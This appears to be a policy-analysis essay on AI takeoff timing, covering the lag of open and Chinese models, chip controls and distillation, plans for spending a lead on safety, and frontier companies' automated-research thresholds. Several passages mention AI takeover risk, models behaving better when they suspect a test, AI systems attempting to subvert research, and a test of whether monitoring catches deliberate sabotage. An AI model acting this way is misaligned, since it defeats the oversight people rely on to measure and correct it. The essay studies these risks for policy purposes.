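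Developers can also train for tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. CAISI's software results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on a well-known public test, and by 36 on a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language. The two tests involve different tasks, so secrecy may not fully explain the larger gap on the private one.

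A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, a technique called distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers, but it may copy abilities unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Interconnects notes that open-weight models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, and that people who use them for long tasks find them less robust.

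A follower that relies on distillation might keep a short lag for years without being able to overtake the leader, since it always needs a better model to copy. Its lag would then be a poor guide to how well it would do alone. If the leader stopped releasing models, the follower might slow down too.

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, gets its full abilities at once. Theft could erase a six-month lead overnight, and no benchmark would show this until the thief used the model. The measured lag therefore applies only to followers who have to train their own models.

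Benchmarks measure what one copy of a model can do, so they miss differences in computing power, which limits how many copies a country could run and how many experiments its researchers could try. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. With equally good models, developers in the United States could run about seven times as many copies as developers in China. If AI systems do most of the research during a takeoff, a country with more computing power might soon pull ahead of one with equal benchmark scores.

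Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad, so they have had more computing power than China's 10% implies.

### Can policy change the lag?

Earlier US controls covered exports of advanced chips, but Chinese companies could get around them by renting the chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this loophole. It requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

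Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas access entirely, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

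A longer interval between releases raises the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company's models are always three months behind on the day they come out. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If it releases one a year, its lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released good models in between, and more if the chip shortage also made each new model worse.

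American companies have been making distillation harder at the same time. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Chip controls and distillation safeguards may work better together than separately. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers draw on the abilities of American models.

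This is reasonable evidence that policy can change the lag, but most of it is forecasts from unnamed people, and the rule is only a few weeks old. Chinese companies may also find ways to manage with fewer chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size. A company that can no longer rent chips or copy answers has more reason to steal a model.

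Chip controls affect only some of the followers. Even if they doubled China's lag, the leading American company would still have American rivals only weeks behind it.

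## What can a lead buy, and how much is enough?

A company whose rivals are only weeks behind can't stop for long without losing first place. With a longer lead, it could "spend the lead" by slowing down and using the time for safety work before anyone else built an equally dangerous system.

### Spending the lead step by step

Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest follower. It keeps developing its AI up to a level it has chosen in advance, ideally one where the AI can do a lot of safety research but can't yet overpower people. It then stops building more capable models and moves its staff and chips to safety work. When it resumes development, it still has part of its lead in reserve. Without a reserve, it would have to take the most dangerous steps at its rivals' pace. The time it can spend is:

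usable lead = total lead − reserve − time lost to leaks and theft

If the company keeps two months in reserve, and leaked research lets the follower catch up three months sooner, the company can use only four months of its nine-month lead. Better security that halved the loss from leaks would add a month and a half. That is as good as lengthening the lead by the same amount, and it doesn't require the company to develop dangerous AI any sooner. If a thief copied the model itself, the company would have no lead left.

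The company could also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a fraction *φ* of the follower's pace, the slow period lasts:

usable lead / (1 − *φ*)

With four usable months, the company could stop advancing its AI's capabilities for four months, advance them at half the follower's pace for eight months, or advance them at 80% of that pace for 20 months. If progress is proportional to the resources a company devotes to it, and the two companies are otherwise equally fast, all three options allow the same total safety effort. A full stop frees all of the company's resources for four months, which is equivalent to freeing a fifth of them for 20 months. The longer period suits research whose steps have to happen in order. But the company's AI keeps getting more capable during a partial slowdown, so it could become dangerous long before the 20 months are over.

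### Greenblatt's five plans

How much time developers get depends on who is willing to slow down. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by political will and adds a Plan E for the case where almost nobody tries.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
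| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, not the results of an experiment or model. They also reflect more than the time available, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably be more careful in many other ways. A company that happened to have a ten-year lead should therefore not expect a risk as low as 7%.

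Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. A plan that would greatly reduce the risk may be a poor use of effort if governments are very unlikely to adopt it.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how a version of Plan A could work. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

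According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the two countries reach a deal in 2029. They declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. Development resumes in 2030 under shared limits. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, they stop making it more capable and spend about five years learning how to align it before moving towards superintelligence.

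Nobody has to spend a lead under this plan, because everyone slows down together. The time still runs out eventually. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives three reasons why the countries should finish within a decade or two:

- **The deal could collapse.** The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.
- **A country could cheat.** The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.
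- **Technology improves.** If researchers could train dangerous AI on a university's computers, inspectors could no longer find every project.

The secret project is the follower here. In one branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million. It advances so slowly because it has so few chips, assuming it can't copy better algorithms from everyone else.

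The plan also tries to protect the time gained if the deal collapses. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could more easily destroy or seize them. A country that broke the deal would therefore lose much of its computing power and could not race ahead with everything it had built under the agreement.

Hamamoto also reports how Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, compares its alternatives. The second and third columns give Lifland's median estimates if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

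| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: Sabotage of China's AI projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: Leading company spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
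| D: Race with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Plan A lasts about six times as long as Plan D, but Lifland expects it to provide about 5,000 times as much safety work (a million researcher-years instead of 200).

### When should a company with a short lead slow down?

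Most companies can't count on six years. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, also wrote a roadmap for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. They describe it as a very rough draft.

By default, they would have the company keep advancing its AI until it is capable enough to take over AI research and safety research from people. The company would then stop improving the AI's general abilities and spend most of its lead making it trustworthy and better at safety work. If this succeeded, the company would deliberately put the AI in charge of further AI development, a step they call handoff. The company would save some of its lead for after handoff because the AI would also need time to make its successors safe.

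The case for slowing down late is the one Carlsmith made, that a pause yields more safety work once AI can do more of it. In one of the roadmap's estimates, safety research speeds up by the 0.6th power of the speed-up in AI research:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

Larsen's 80% confidence interval for the AI research speed-up at the recommended stopping point runs from fivefold to 100-fold. By this formula, safety research would then be 2.6 to 16 times as fast as without AI. Three months of usable lead at that point would allow between about eight months and four years of safety work at the pre-AI pace, compared with only three months if the lead were used before AI could help. The advantage shrinks if people can't check the AI's results quickly enough.

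Waiting also gives a dangerous system more chances to do harm before the pause. Let *s*₁ be the chance of success if the company pauses early, *s*₂ the chance if it reaches the later level safely and pauses there, and *ρ* the risk of a catastrophe on the way. Waiting is better if:

(1 − *ρ*) × *s*₂ > *s*₁

If an early pause has a 30% chance of success and a late one has 50%, waiting is better as long as the risk of losing control before the late pause is below 40%. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of this risk in exchange for more time at the later capability level. They would stop sooner if the company could no longer control its AI, or if its lead were long enough for both an early pause and a late one. They would continue past the later level if the company could reliably control more capable AI and get more useful work from it.

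If a rival advances mainly by stealing, the leader can slow to the pace the rival could manage alone and give up almost nothing. Suppose Chinese developers would need two years to get through a takeoff on their own, while American companies would need one, but China would steal each American advance as it was made. The American companies would then have no lead to lose. If they all slowed to the pace China could manage without their secrets, everyone would have two years instead of one, and China's relative position would not improve. The American companies would have to coordinate, since otherwise one would overtake the rest, and they would need a good estimate of how fast China could go alone.

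**Giving up the lead.** A company could also stop for good, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research, offering the results to whoever took its place. Stopping would show governments that the company took the danger seriously enough to give up its lead. But the new leader might ignore the research, and the roadmap calls it quite unlikely that a chief executive would agree.

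The company could use some of its AI's work to gain more time, for instance by designing devices that let countries verify a slowdown. Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of their roadmap. They recommend the roadmap only for a company that has so little time and can't get more.

### How much does each extra year help?

Larsen has suggested that the important thing is how the likelihood of successful alignment rises with the years of lead spent during takeoff. He expected a lead of years or decades to make success substantially more likely than no lead, and said the team was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected on the question.

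The best plan depends on the shape of this curve as well as its height. The table shows three invented curves.

| Shape of the curve | No lead spent | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep at first | 30% | 55% | 70% | 72% |
| Nearly flat | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Stepped | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Suppose each month of delay costs one percentage point, because a careless rival might overtake or some other disaster might happen.

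On the steep curve, the first three months add 25 points and subtract three, and the next nine add 15 and subtract nine. The second year adds only two points and subtracts 12. A company with a one-year lead should use it, but would gain little from a treaty that extended its lead.

On the nearly flat curve, no pause in the table does more good than harm. But a 10% chance of success is no reason to hurry either. If these odds are right, people should try to prevent anyone from building the system, or look for a safety method that works much better than the current ones.

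The stepped curve would apply if alignment depended on one discovery that takes two years to make. A company that used up a one-year lead would give up its position and gain nothing. Using two years would gain 60 points and lose 24, so the company should look for a treaty or regulation that gives it the full two years.

Nobody knows which curve is right. If all three are equally likely, the expected success rate is 20% with no pause, 29% after three months, 34% after 12 and 55% after 24. After subtracting the penalty for delay, 24 months is the best choice in the table. If the company can pause for at most a year, three months is better than 12, so the best use of a short lead can be quite different from the first part of a longer plan.

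Lifland's estimates give only a rough idea of the real curve. Plan C lasts about five weeks longer than Plan D, and its chance of success is 15 percentage points higher. A curve that plotted success against time alone would look extremely steep there. But the company in Plan C also puts much more of its effort into safety, which probably explains most of the difference. Plan B adds another year or two but only ten more points, partly because sabotage could lead to war.

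Estimates of how large the risk is differ widely. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo and Larsen put the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo's estimate is 90% and Greenblatt's is 45%. The figures for the two plans rest on somewhat different assumptions, but they suggest that both men think spending the lead reduces the risk by 20 to 25 percentage points. Both should therefore advise a leading company to spend its lead, even though Kokotajlo thinks a takeover would still be more likely than not.

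The estimates also depend heavily on each plan's definition. Individual authors' estimates of takeover risk under *AI 2040*'s Plan A range from 19% to 30%. Nine months earlier, Greenblatt estimated the risk under his own Plan A at 7%.

### Would a leader actually spend its lead?

In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C, the leading company grudgingly pauses when AI is about to automate its research, and its competitors catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and the race resumes. *AI 2040* rates this plan as better than an all-out race but still bad. All five authors who gave estimates think the race is the most likely path.

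Regulation could make it easier to hold back. If a rule applies to every American company, none of them falls behind the others by obeying it, and the lead that matters is their longer lead over foreign developers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several such rules, including a temporary pause, a minimum share of computing power for safety work, and a ban on using the newest models to automate AI research. The project also argued that slowing American companies would slow China, which would have less to copy.

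People can also use the promise of a later pause to justify racing now. Suppose every company would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months at its ordinary pace. One company races, gets there in 18 months and then pauses for six. The world still has 24 months before anyone goes further, and the company has had six months to study a much more capable system. But if its rivals speed up in response and arrive in 20 months, the lead is only two months and the world has lost four months. The argument for racing therefore holds only if rivals don't react and the leader keeps its promise.

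### Who should hold the lead?

A company that stays far ahead through a takeoff could become extremely powerful, whether or not it uses its lead for safety. The roadmap describes ways a leader might stop its competitors after handoff, and some of them, such as hacking their projects or building an army, would amount to seizing power. Plan B has a similar problem because it merges work from the main American companies into a project that the president ultimately controls.

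*AI 2040* proposes removing the lead. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that Plan A would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. They would also publish their training methods so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and hidden biases. This would make it harder for one group to take over, but if the agreement failed, there would be no careful leader with time to spare.

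In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario skips the hardest part of the negotiation. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military sites and how to divide the gains. He argues that Plan A avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want.

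Alexander mostly agrees about why China would accept the agreement. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It is harder to explain why the United States would accept. Lifland estimates a 40% chance of avoiding takeover if the leading company uses its lead on its own, and a 72% chance under the international agreement. A president who mainly feared losing control of AI would consider that an excellent trade, but one who mainly feared China would see it as giving up an advantage in exchange for a promise.

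A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario thinks it makes this rivalry sound too inevitable. The consultant expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would make their leaders more cautious about going faster. A story in which the two countries race by default could encourage them to do so. The consultant thinks domestic rules should come first and that a treaty built on them would be more robust. If the consultant is right, a company that slowed down would keep its lead for longer than the scenario assumes.

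The project has since moved some way towards this position, writing in August that starting with domestic regulation may be good in practice. But Kokotajlo rejected the consultant's separate criticism that the scenario too readily assumes a sudden acceleration. He replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than the project's earlier scenario predicted, and that AI's most important effect so far is probably speeding up AI research.

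### A controlled slowdown or a halt?

Supporters of a full halt doubt that any lead a company could realistically get would be enough. Using a lead late depends on AI that is capable enough to do the hard parts of safety research and still safe enough to use. They expect AI that capable to be too dangerous and untrustworthy already. If so, the late pause the roadmap recommends would come after the point of no return. Many would rather wait decades to build superintelligence, perhaps until people have found ways to increase human intelligence.

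*AI 2040* calls the halt Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. It still favors Plan A because it predicts that an agreement to halt would collapse within about a decade. Researchers would have had only weaker AI to study until then, so they would have made less progress on alignment by the time the race resumed. Larsen adds that international agreements of this kind often broke down in the team's war games.

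An invented example shows how the choice depends on these two disagreements. Suppose a controlled slowdown needs an agreement to last ten years and a halt needs it to last 30. If the agreement lasts long enough, the halt has a 95% chance of success, while the slowdown has a 75% chance if alignment is fairly easy and 30% if it is hard. If the agreement collapses too early for the chosen plan, that plan fails.

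| Chance of collapse each year | Slowdown, if alignment is fairly easy | Slowdown, if alignment is hard | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 18% | 20% |
| 1% | 68% | 27% | 70% |

The slowdown is clearly better when alignment is fairly easy and agreements are fragile, and the halt is much better when alignment is hard and agreements are durable. In the other two cases the options are close, so people who agree only about how hard alignment is, or only about how durable agreements are, may choose differently.

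Supporters of a halt have suggested dismantling advanced chip factories, and the machines those factories need, to make the agreement more durable. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A, but he worried that a small secret project would then matter much more. A project with 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside the huge legal data centres of Plan A, but it might have a real advantage in a world that had stopped making chips.

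Both sides would start with nearly the same steps: counting the world's AI chips, setting up inspections and stopping new training runs. One supporter of a halt described a halt as Plan A plus two or three more steps, and saw little reason to think those would be especially hard once governments had taken the earlier ones. Governments would not have to choose between the plans until after the pause had begun. *AI 2040* would restart training within about a year, while supporters of a halt would continue the pause.

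## Can any of these quantities be tracked while takeoff is under way?

Governments need to know when to begin a slowdown or a halt. The iteration window ends when somebody has a catastrophically dangerous system, and the warning interval ends at the point of no return. Nobody can date either event in advance, so people have to estimate the time left from earlier signs.

Developers can measure the frontier's capability and how fast it advances, at least on tests, but they can only guess the level at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 imply that the frontier gains about 16 points a year. At that rate, six months are left if the dangerous level is 182 points, and 18 months if it is 198.

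Most practical proposals name an observable sign and an action to take when it appears, rather than guessing where that level lies. The table gives a possible sign for each quantity.

| Quantity | Starts when | Ends when | Earliest observable sign | Who holds the data | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed | AI reaches human level | AI becomes superintelligent | AI research speeds up | Leading developers | The result depends on the choice of tests |
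| Iteration window | The first near-dangerous system exists | The first catastrophically dangerous system exists | Models cause or attempt harm in tests or internal use | Developers and government testers | Models may behave better when they suspect a test |
| Warning interval | The first clear warning sign appears | The point of no return arrives | A sign that governments named beforehand | Usually developers first | People may notice the sign months late |
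| Response time | The first clear warning sign appears | The response takes effect | Delays in past incidents and practice exercises | Governments and developers | A real crisis may be harder than an exercise |
| Lead | The frontier developer reaches a capability | A follower reaches it | A follower equals an older frontier model | Independent testers, for released models | Companies may have better models in private |
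| Useful safety work | The first near-dangerous system exists | The first catastrophically dangerous system exists | Safety teams speed up more or less than capability teams | Developers | Much of the extra output may be unsound |

### What do companies' thresholds trigger?

The leading developers have thresholds for AI that automates their own research. These are triggers for action, so they only have to be early and clear enough to act on, even if they don't mark the beginning of takeoff.

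The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two alternative conditions. The first is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress", AI research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

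Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, together they would give a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would give an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

Once it meets either condition, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers
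- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its findings, with at least one external review

None of these is a pause, and Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can already make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. The first commitment may never apply, because American rivals are only weeks behind.

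OpenAI set a higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The "critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that could replace any Google team working to improve AI. At either level, Google DeepMind would mainly strengthen protection against theft and review the safety case before large-scale use.

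Progress at twice the historical rate would meet Anthropic's numerical condition but fall well short of OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the speedup was substantial.

### How did Anthropic's threshold work in practice?

Anthropic spent much of 2026 deciding whether it had crossed its threshold. In February it concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic's models had reached the top of its research tests. METR's original review (2026) found this evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because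 later evidence suggested that the model could not do the research on its own.

Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

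In November, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold by itself.

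If Anthropic had in fact crossed it by 15 July, the public found out 118 days later. Part of the problem is that a threshold is exact and the measurements are not. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. A company could instead act once the probability that it has crossed the threshold is high enough. If *c* is the cost of responding unnecessarily and *m* is the cost of responding too late, it should act when:

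probability of having crossed > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If responding too late would be nine times as bad as responding unnecessarily, the company should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. Anthropic considered a crossing plausible in August, which by that standard would probably have been enough reason to begin its response.

### Have companies changed thresholds as they approached them?

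Anthropic has changed this threshold repeatedly. Under its 2024 policy, a model would have crossed it by being able to either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate progress. In March 2025 the company split these into two thresholds. By July 2026 the condition about replacing researchers covered its entire research staff.

The consequences also changed. Under its earlier policies, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

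The July revision settled that the threshold would not be met if AI were making research dramatically faster but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of self-reinforcing acceleration. That is sensible, but the company made the change a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold.

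An earlier Anthropic threshold, for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help, originally triggered stricter safeguards automatically. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a checkpoint that would prompt more tests and faster preparation, explaining that the abilities it had first considered did not need the stricter safeguards. The company also lengthened the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left too little time to improve the tests.

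None of this proves that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic published each change with a reason, and in November it declared that it had crossed the revised threshold. But a trigger loses much of its value if the company that must act on it can change both the condition and the consequence. Companies could reduce the problem by still reporting against the old threshold after a revision, and by letting an outside body decide whether they have crossed it.

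A company can also miss a problem without changing any rules. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models for chemical or biological weapons.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Companies could detect a crossing sooner if they had better data than a small staff survey provides. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Some require experiments. For example, a company could tell an AI to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its systems, and count how often its monitoring catches the attempt. Others come from ordinary records, such as records of how researchers spend their time and which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

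A company's spending may also indicate whether AI is replacing its researchers. If it is, computing power should make up a growing share of the research budget, and more of that computing power should go to running the company's own models.

Several metrics help estimate what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a week that a person should check, and staff check 800, leaving a gap of 200. If the number of changes that need checking doubles and staff still check 800, the gap grows to 1,200. If the company reported only the number of checks, its reports would not show this increase.

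None of the 14 metrics measures an interval directly, but some would improve estimates of one. Chan and colleagues want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capability research. That ratio helps determine how much safety work people can finish in time. A rise in real attempts by AI systems to subvert research could be the first sign of a warning interval. The metrics mostly leave out the lead, because most of them describe one company at a time.

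Each metric has weaknesses. Tests can leak into training data, and models may recognise them. Staff may misjudge how much AI helps. The amount of code a company produces is also a poor guide to its research speed. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argues that a large rise in code can greatly overstate the gain in research, because when code is easier to produce, engineers write more of it for ideas they once would not have thought worth trying. If coding used to be half of the work, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding could only double the number of projects. A company that produced several times as much code might therefore be doing research less than twice as fast.

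Chan and colleagues recommend looking at several metrics together. If AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions and its work also contains more errors, that is more worrying than either change alone.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has said what value of these metrics would show excessive risk. It also criticises the metrics companies already report for leaving out whether staff still understand the research. Without agreed limits, a company could publish steadily worse figures and never have to act. Chan and colleagues' data are still necessary, since nobody can set a sensible limit on something they have never measured. But companies should agree on limits before the figures look alarming.

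### How much do companies know before everyone else?

Outsiders see most of this evidence late, if at all. For a government, the useful part of a warning interval is:

time left for government = warning interval − time for the company to notice − time for the company to tell the government

The public may have heard about Anthropic's threshold after a delay of 118 days. If officials heard that late, a six-month interval would shrink to about two months. Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier, a shorter gap than that delay. A developer that close behind could catch up with a private model before most people knew it existed.

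The same delay shortens the iteration window for outside researchers, who can't study a fault in a model they have never heard of. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, describes an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The August report covered models as of 15 July but came out on 14 August, so the public was at least 30 days behind.

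Public models alone can also hide a change in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the usual rate. Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Including recent ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 with other companies' models included.

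Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Publishing evidence that would help the public judge the danger might also shorten the lead. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government that can keep it secret. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and how companies divide their computing power and research spending. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

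Anthropic's policy limits some delays. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already described. But the 30 days begin with that decision, which may come long after staff start using the model. The new state laws on incident reporting have a similar limitation.

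According to Lawfare's article on AI licensing, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test the models for dangerous abilities and warn the people who would have to defend against them.

Access thirty days before release may still come late in a model's life. If a company uses a model internally for 120 days before releasing it, officials would first see it on day 90, after the company had spent three months using it to help build its successor. Access that depends on a release date also does little about models that a company never intends to release. A rule that counted from a model's first large-scale internal use would give governments access much earlier. This would matter most for research automation, which can begin without any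 customers.

### What do current forecasts estimate?

Forecasts could in principle make up for missing data, but most of them predict when milestones will be reached. The headline forecasts in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update are dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so they measure only raw speed. The update gives no separate headline estimate of the iteration window, the warning interval or the lead, although it warns that China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher.

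In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, respondents also forecast a date. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Other questions covered the risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control and how to divide resources between causes, but none covered how much warning people would get. The dates still had some bearing on decisions, since respondents who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

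Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* come closer to what decision-makers need. If companies race, the estimated gap between fully automated coding and AI capable of takeover is about one year. A government could use this to judge roughly how much time it had left, provided it learned promptly that coding had been fully automated.

It is possible to derive a rough warning interval from the November forecasts. Suppose Anthropic's announcement on 10 November was the warning, and the point of no return comes when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. Lifland and colleagues consider that a dangerous moment, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system before using it to improve AI further. Their methods give very different intervals:

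| Forecasting method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Time after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimated acceleration | February 2027 | About 3 months |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | About 8 or 10 months |
| Continued growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 | About a year |
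| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | About 19 months |

A law that took nine months to pass and take effect would be six months late under the first forecast. It could be a month early or a month late under the second, and would be about ten months early under the last. The true point of no return might also come well before or after this milestone.

The forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The shift of more than a year is longer than most of the intervals in the table.

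One difficulty is choosing what to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and that 50% gain doubles every four months, they will work twice as fast in four months and three times as fast in eight. This speedup is closer to the effect that matters, but AI companies have the best data on it.

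Forecasters could make their work more useful by publishing the probability that a nine-month response, begun when a company crosses a named threshold, would finish before the point of no return. This would still require a guess about when that point is, but a government could weigh the probability directly against the drawbacks of acting now.

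## What if the measures point in opposite directions?

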